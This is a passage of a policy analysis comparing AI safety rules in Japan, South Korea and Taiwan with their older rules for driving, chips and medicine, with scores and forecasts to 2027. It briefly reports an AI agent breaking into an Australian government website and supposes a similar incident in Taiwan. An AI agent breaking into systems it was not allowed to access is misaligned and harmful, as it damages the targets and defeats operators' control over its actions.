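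The committee created a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which must identify ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027. Another task force has until March to prepare a system for assessing AI security and at least three scenarios for failures at AI data centres and recovery from them. Neither will impose duties on companies, but their findings could help a ministry argue for a new law.

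South Korean officials also fear losing access to the best American models. The United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June. In August, Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice chairman, warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha, who used to run an AI centre at the Korean company Naver Cloud, wants South Korea to keep its own ability to build frontier models. The state project to develop them faces doubts about whether its models can compete.

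This fear could weaken safety rules, because a government that depends on an American developer may hesitate to fine it. If South Korea builds its own successful model, the ministry will have to enforce the rules against a state-funded national champion. However, worry about dependence does not always prevent stricter rules. Japan's July plan warned against relying too much on one country or company, and its government still proposed duties for foreign developers afterward.

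### Taiwan's method for classifying risk

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced its AI Risk Classification Framework on 7 July 2026. Government agencies must follow it, but private companies don't have to, as the lawyer Ken-Ying Tseng explains in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*. A company has duties under it only when its industry's regulator uses the framework to make a rule.

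The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework* has four steps. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the labour ministry would first list how employers use AI or might soon use it. It would then identify what could go wrong, such as discrimination against women, and assess how serious the harm would be. Finally, it would choose a response. According to Tseng, that could be guidelines that the industry applies to itself, screening or a licence before use, or a new law to restrict or ban the tool.

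Taiwan could therefore end up with stricter rules for some uses than South Korea, whose act bans no use of AI.

The framework still leaves no single ministry clearly responsible for frontier models. Health officials could require hospitals to check the AI they buy, and financial regulators could require the same of banks, without anyone requiring the developer to make the model safer.

### Why Japan is adding penalties

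Fear of cyberattack best explains the content of the Japanese draft. The proposed duties concern attacks, weapons and loss of control, and leave discrimination and deepfakes to other laws and guidelines. On 9 November, at an international conference on AI security hosted by the French government, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about reviewing the AI law. The working group also cited growing concern since the start of 2026 about misuse and unexpected behaviour.

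But South Korea and Taiwan face the same danger and responded differently. South Korea is only weak evidence against this explanation, because its AI Basic Act already contained a duty covering frontier AI, so the government had less to add. Taiwan's law has no such duty, and the government's main step in 2026 was a method for agencies, so fear of attack alone evidently doesn't produce binding rules within a year.

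Foreign laws help explain the form of the Japanese draft, since the working group cited those of California and the European Union and wanted Japan's duties to be compatible with them. They explain its timing less well, because the EU had already adopted its law when Japan's parliament chose an act without penalties in May 2025. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, may have influenced the timing more. American developers already have to follow it at home, so a similar Japanese rule adds less to their costs and is less likely to keep their services out of Japan.

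A third possibility is that Japan accepts strict duties because foreign developers would bear most of the cost. Jiji Press named two American companies as the apparent targets. Japanese firms that only use those companies' models would probably have lighter duties, and the government is reviewing thousands of other rules for their benefit.

The model introduced earlier shows why this is hard to tell apart from greater fear of harm. With w = 0.6, c = 1, e = 0 and h = 1, the best strictness was 0.25. Doubling the harm, h, raised it to 0.625. Suppose instead that the harm stays at 1, but the cost to domestic industry, c, falls to 0.5 because foreign companies bear the rest:

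s = 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.4 × 1) = 0.625

The result is the same, so a stricter law alone doesn't show whether the government has become more afraid or has found a rule that costs its own companies less. In both cases the weight on competitiveness, w, stays at 0.6, so the working group could truthfully say that Japan's basic policy doesn't need to change.

American companies already led in frontier AI in 2025, when Japan chose not to impose penalties, so the burden on foreign companies can't explain why the government changed its mind a year later. During that year, models became more capable, California's law took effect and some companies refused to cooperate with official inquiries. The burden on foreign companies probably made the new duties easier for Japanese industry to accept. The draft is also hard to dismiss as protectionism because Anthropic, an American company, asked for binding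 rules.

The government's choice of which models to cover will be a better test. If it sets the threshold just above the best Japanese models, even though these could also help an attacker, that will suggest it wanted to spare domestic developers. If it bases the threshold on measured ability to cause harm, SB Intuitions and other Japanese developers will face the same duties once their models are capable enough.

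## How well the earlier industries predict AI safety policy

In driving, chips and medicine, all three governments wrote mostly binding safety rules but often failed to check whether companies followed them. Checking was also weak for AI, but only South Korea followed the earlier pattern of binding rules at first.

### Scoring the rules

The table converts the earlier judgements to scores from 0 to 2. A dash marks a dimension with too little evidence to score, and the percentages exclude it. The AI rows cover the laws in force in early December 2026, plus Japan's draft.

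| Rules | Legal force | Scope | Timing | Sanctions | Independence | Enforcement | Share of possible points | Share if enforcement counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, Japan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 83% | 79% |
| Driving, South Korea | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | 70% | 70% |
| Driving, Taiwan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 70% | 70% |
| Chips, Japan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 60% | 60% |
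| Chips, South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 64% |
| Chips, Taiwan | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 64% |
| Medicine, Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 79% |
| Medicine, South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 71% |
| Medicine, Taiwan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 64% |
| AI, Japan | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 42% | 43% |
| AI, South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 50% | 50% |
| AI, Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 10% | 10% |
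| AI, Japan's draft | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 50% | 50% |

Several scores could reasonably be a point higher or lower. Korea's driving rules score 2 for legal force because the ministry can waive some standards only in pilot zones. In the chip industry, Korea scores 1 for scope because chipmakers use many chemicals in amounts too small for full registration. It scores 2 for sanctions because an executive can go to prison over a worker's death. Its poor record on diseases that develop slowly counts against its enforcement score instead. Taiwan's chip rules score 1 for timing because factories in the Houli park kept running after a court cancelled the park's environmental approval. They score 1 for sanctions because even the higher pollution fine of NT$20 million is small for a large chipmaker.

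In medicine, all three countries score 1 for timing because companies can sell some products on early evidence, and 1 for scope because hospitals or clinics can offer cell treatments under easier rules. Korea scores 2 for independence because its drug regulator answers to the prime minister rather than the health ministry. Japan scores 2 for enforcement because HeartSheet and Collategene both left the market after later evidence proved disappointing, though a stricter judge would give it 1 because HeartSheet's maker got three extra years. Taiwan scores 1 for enforcement, based largely on one rejected vaccine.

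Korea's AI law has no enforcement score because its grace period already lowers its timing score, and a 0 for enforcement would count the grace period twice. Japan's current law scores 1 for enforcement because officials made inquiries, although some companies refused to help. The Japanese draft scores 1 for timing because the outline leaves open whether companies must act before release. It scores 0 for independence on the assumption that the Cabinet Office, which also promotes AI, would enforce it.

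Counting enforcement double moves Japan's medical rules from joint second place to joint first, level with its driving rules, but doesn't otherwise change the ranking. The ranking of the AI laws is less stable. If Korea's law scored 0 for enforcement instead of a dash, its total would fall to 42 per cent, level with Japan's. If enforcement also counted double, Korea's total would be 36 per cent, below Japan's 43.

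Averaged over the three earlier industries, Japan scores 73 per cent, Korea 71 and Taiwan 68. Their AI laws score 42, 50 and 10. The earlier scores therefore did not predict that Taiwan's AI law would be so much weaker than Korea's. They also predicted stricter laws than any of the three countries passed.

The laws' ages explain part of the gap. Japan's vehicle and drug rules developed over decades, while all three AI laws are less than two years old. If the AI laws develop as drug law did, their low scores may be due more to how new they are than to what the governments want.

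The older industries were a better guide to who enforces the AI rules. Only one of the nine sets of rules for those industries scores 2 for independence, and none of the AI laws does.

### The five predictions

The first prediction, that domestic champions would face lighter obligations than foreign firms, fits the earlier industries poorly. Japan and Korea admitted American and Chinese robotaxi companies without imposing obviously harsher rules on them, and Taiwan's regulator rejected a Taiwanese vaccine during a shortage.

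The AI record comes closer to showing that officials design rules to favour local companies, but so far it doesn't settle the matter. Faisal reports that under Japan's draft, the government would designate companies by their number of users and the performance of their products. That test is formally neutral, but today it would select mostly foreign companies. Disruptive Competition Project's *Balancing Risk and Innovation*, which takes the technology industry's side, argues that Korea's compute threshold, local representative requirement and possible on-site inspections burden American developers most. But a rule for the most capable models would fall mainly on American companies even if no official wanted to favour local ones, because American companies make most of those models.

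As the second prediction held, governments usually delayed or narrowed rules that the public wanted and industry disliked. After the Gumi chemical leak, Korean lawmakers reduced the fines they had first proposed. They later passed an AI law, which the science ministry softened with a grace period and a threshold for the frontier duty that few models will reach. Japan's parliament answered worries about deepfakes with nonbinding resolutions. This prediction has the best support in both records, but it was the easiest to satisfy, since most laws in most democracies are compromises.

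Stricter rules have followed accidents less closely in AI than in the earlier industries. In those industries, rules tightened within about two years of the Gumi leak, the river pollution in Kaohsiung and the Fukushima disaster, though not after the minor crashes of automated vehicles. In AI, the Lee Luda scandal of December 2020 led to bills within a year, but Korea's binding law took four years. Japan is now tightening its law without a comparable accident at home.

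Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) helps to explain Japan's move toward penalties. In December 2024 a government panel advised limiting legal rules to matters where the state could not expect companies to act voluntarily. It also wanted a law letting officials ask Japanese and foreign companies for information. Some companies later refused such requests, which met the panel's condition for stricter rules, so the government could propose penalties without giving up its earlier principle.

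Cars give some support to the fourth prediction, that rules would be stricter where foreign buyers need to trust a product. Japan's driving rules score 83 per cent and its chip rules 60 per cent, but in Korea and Taiwan the gap is only about three percentage points. AI does not support the prediction yet, because Japan's plan to sell trustworthy AI has produced no binding rule, and Korea's frontier duty and Japan's draft both concern models used domestically, many of them imported.

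Among the older industries, only chips offer a good test of the fifth prediction, which concerns secrecy, and Korea's 2019 technology law strongly supports it. The Korean AI act also fits, since its only prison sentence is for leaking companies' confidential information. Japan's draft fits less well. If parliament adopts the prison terms and the penalties for false reports that Faisal describes, the gap between penalties for leaking secrets and for breaking safety rules will narrow. It won't close, because Japan's trade secrets law already allows up to ten years in prison.

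### Is the developmental state the cause?

If light AI rules were mainly caused by a history of governments steering industry, places without that history should have kept stricter rules. The European Union only partly did. In late July 2026 it postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2027. Haggard and McKinney attribute the delay to technical standards that were not ready, so the delay is weak evidence that European governments had changed their minds about safety. It still gives companies that sell hiring tools sixteen more months without those rules.

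The EU has given ordinary business users of AI more time but kept binding rules for the most capable models. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The duties to disclose chatbots and label generated material began to apply the same day, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. Japan is moving towards a similar combination from the opposite direction.

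The United States was Chalmers Johnson's example of a regulatory state, yet its federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 White House order on the security of frontier models places no binding duties on developers. An earlier order, from December, aimed to limit conflicting state laws. Members of Congress have proposed going further, but none of their proposals is law. In October 2026 one member circulated a draft that would make developers liable when an AI system injures someone through conduct that would be negligent or criminal in a person. A separate bill would hold the developers and operators of AI agents responsible for hacking by their systems, according to *美國聯邦政府 AI 治理加速* (葉, 2026).

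American states have gone further. California already requires large developers to publish how they manage safety and protects employees who report dangers. New York will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law is hard to reconcile with any theory that governments shield their leading companies from strict rules, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there.

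Australia has moved fastest to tighten its AI rules after an incident. In September 2026 OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had broken into an official website, and the government judged that the company had disclosed too little. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (김, 2026) reports that by November the government had announced plans for independent evaluations, compulsory incident reports and a new regulator. The government has not yet decided which companies the law will cover or when it will take effect.

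The government has also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of how it would handle an AI-driven cyber incident, including one for liability for "failure to prevent" harm. 葉 (2026), in *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害*, explains that a developer could commit a crime if it had not taken reasonable precautions and its model did harm. Britain introduced this kind of offence for bribery in 2010, but it applies only if someone acting for the company has paid a bribe, whereas the Australian offence would be triggered by the harmful output itself.

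The accident theory and the simple model both fit Australia better than they fit Japan or Korea. The simple model does so because a country with few frontier developers of its own bears little of the burden of regulating them. Neither explanation requires a country to have a developmental state.

Shared pressures therefore seem to explain more of the recent changes than East Asian history does. Governments fear cyberattacks and AI systems that act outside their instructions, so they regulate a few powerful models. They also want ordinary companies to use AI, so they delay or lighten the rules for everyday uses. The American federal government and Taiwan have so far acted mainly to encourage companies to use AI.

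History may explain the form of the rules better. Korea and Japan both prefer indirect penalties, whereas the EU and California penalise the breach itself and Australia is considering doing so. Japan's working group rejected direct penalties for what companies do or fail to do when they develop or use AI, according to 日本時事新聞. The East Asian form resembles administrative guidance backed by a fine. But workplace safety inspectors in many countries also give orders before they punish, so the form is not uniquely East Asian.

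Dual mandates to promote and regulate an industry aren't unique to East Asia. The European Commission promotes European AI and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Australia's plan for a dedicated regulator contrasts more clearly with South Korea and Japan, provided the new body isn't given targets for attracting investment.

### Limits of the method

The nine sets of rules in the three countries are not independent tests, because the same ministries are involved in more than one of them and governments react to their neighbours, as Japan did to Korea's early stem cell approvals. There are also only five predictions. Even if the theory were worthless and each prediction had an even chance of coming true, three or more would come true half the time.

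The choice of cases probably biases the enforcement scores downward. Samsung's sick workers, Invossa and HeartSheet attracted attention because something had gone wrong, while inspections that prevent leaks are rarely written about. Hakariya and colleagues studied only the Japanese products with conditional approval, where weak evidence was most likely. To correct for this bias, a researcher could take every approval or inspection in a fixed period and count how many failures officials caught.

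The scores are rough. A one-point change moves a set of rules by eight to ten percentage points, enough to reorder much of the table. Having a second person score the same evidence would show which rankings are secure.

It is even harder to separate the effect of a government's rhetoric from that of its economic interests. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development of frontier AI, a spokeswoman for Taiwan's cabinet responded with the premier's phrase "computing power is national power". 謝 (2026), in *AI「降速」聲浪！*, reports that officials also stressed strong demand from customers. Taiwan makes the chips for much of the world's AI, so a slowdown would cost it money regardless of what its government says. Three countries are too few to tell whether the slogan or the export interest influences policy more.

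Some proposals for economic growth include stricter rules. In June 2026, seven members of Japan's regulatory reform council published an opinion on growth strategy, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026). They argued that reform should include new or tougher rules where the risk justifies them, and stronger enforcement so that companies compete on fair terms.

The comparison with older industries is also limited because most leading AI developers are foreign, which leaves officials with fewer ways to stop them. A ministry can threaten to block a foreign service, but many local companies may depend on it by then.

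AI also changes faster than medicine. Developers may replace a model several times during Korea's grace period alone, so a delay that was tolerable in medicine can exempt whole generations of models.

AI safety policy involves national security agencies, which had little to do with cars or cell therapies. These agencies may want strict controls on a model that could help an attacker, but they may also keep test results secret. A country could then have strict rules that outsiders cannot score. The Korean AI act doesn't apply to defence and national security, so its scores don't cover AI systems used for those purposes.

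### Three forecasts to the end of 2027

The probabilities here are the author's judgement. Each combines a few rough guesses, so a reader who disagrees with a guess can replace it and recalculate the probability.

**There is about a 14 per cent chance that South Korea will impose a fine under its AI Basic Act by 31 December 2027.** A fine counts if the science ministry announces it or the Korean press reports it. The grace period runs until at least January 2027, but the ministry has never promised to end it then. *AI기본법 후속 개정안 시행* (한, 2026) reports that officials meant to use the time to consult industry and add examples to the guidelines. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 mostly help the industry, for instance by giving certified AI products an advantage in public purchasing.

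Companies are still unsure what the law requires. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties. Failing to notify users is one of the few breaches that can lead straight to a fine, so cases should be easy to find, but the ministry will hesitate to punish companies for misunderstanding a duty it is still explaining. Business groups are also pressing for changes. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that one federation asked for 19 changes in October and objected to treating AI used only inside a company like a service for customers.

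Suppose there is an even chance that the grace period ends by June 2027. If it does, the ministry would have at least six months to find a breach, hear the company and impose a fine, and the chance of a fine is perhaps 25 per cent. If the grace period continues, a fine would probably require a case of serious harm, and the chance of a fine is about 3 per cent. The overall chance of a fine is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.14.

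An announced extension to 2028 would lower the estimate to about 3 per cent. A fixed end date early in 2027, followed by inspections, would raise it to 30 per cent or more. Even without a fine, companies could have to pay damages for unsafe AI. 이데일리's *“AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다”…집단소송 대비해야* (2026) reports that managers are being advised to worry more about large damages and class actions than about the 30 million won fine.

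**There is about an 85 per cent chance that Japan will enact order powers with penalties by the same date.** Parliament must have passed the law by then, but it need not be in force. The government aims to finish the bill early, and Faisal reports that it plans to submit the bill to the ordinary session of parliament, which usually opens in mid-January. The current law went through a similar process quickly. Parliament passed it five months after the panel's report came out on 26 December 2024. This time the outline appeared a month earlier in the year.

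The chance that the cabinet submits a bill in time is perhaps 92 per cent. The chance that the bill keeps both orders and penalties is about 97 per cent, since the outline, the Jiji Press report and the companies' refusal to cooperate all suggest it will. The chance that the bill passes is put at 95 per cent, because most Japanese cabinet bills do. Multiplying the three gives about an 85 per cent chance that all of this happens.

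American objections are the main risk to the bill, because the first companies affected would be American. Korea's AI act drew similar objections from abroad. Democratic Party lawmakers then proposed in April 2025 to delay parts of it, but the act still took effect on schedule. A political crisis could also push the bill off the agenda. The estimate should rise above 90 per cent if a bill is before parliament in March 2027, and fall to about 50 per cent if the cabinet has not submitted one by the end of April.

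**There is about a 20 per cent chance that Taiwan will place safety duties on private AI developers by then.** To count, a rule must be new, binding and written for AI, and it must require developers to test their systems, manage risks or report incidents. Rules that only require a printed warning, rules that bind only the hospital or bank using the system, and existing medical device rules do not count.

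The timetable leaves almost no room for delay. According to 謝, a deputy head of the National Science and Technology Council said the government would take two years after the AI Basic Act to set up risk management and data governance. That period ends in late December 2027 if counted from the vote, or in January 2028 if counted from the act's publication. *數發部公告AI風險分類框架* (Central News Agency, 2026) reports that the digital ministry's risk framework, which took effect in July 2026, covers 20 kinds of risk in three groups. The framework is a tool for other ministries, not for companies.

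The first rule is most likely to come in health or finance. Both have experienced regulators. According to the same agency's *卓榮泰定調主權AI* (2026), the premier's new AI strategy committee also chose them in June, along with education and the courts, to demonstrate Taiwan's own AI. The chance that at least one ministry adopts a binding AI rule in time is perhaps 45 per cent. If one does, the chance that the rule covers developers as well as users is about 40 per cent, so the chance of both is about 18 per cent. The possibility of a separate law for frontier developers adds about 3 percentage points, for a total of about 21 per cent.

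The estimate would rise to about 40 per cent if the health ministry published a draft rule for makers of medical AI. It might rise as much if an AI agent broke into a Taiwanese government system, in an incident like Australia's, and the public learned of it early in 2027. If no ministry has published a draft rule by the middle of that year, 10 per cent would be more realistic.
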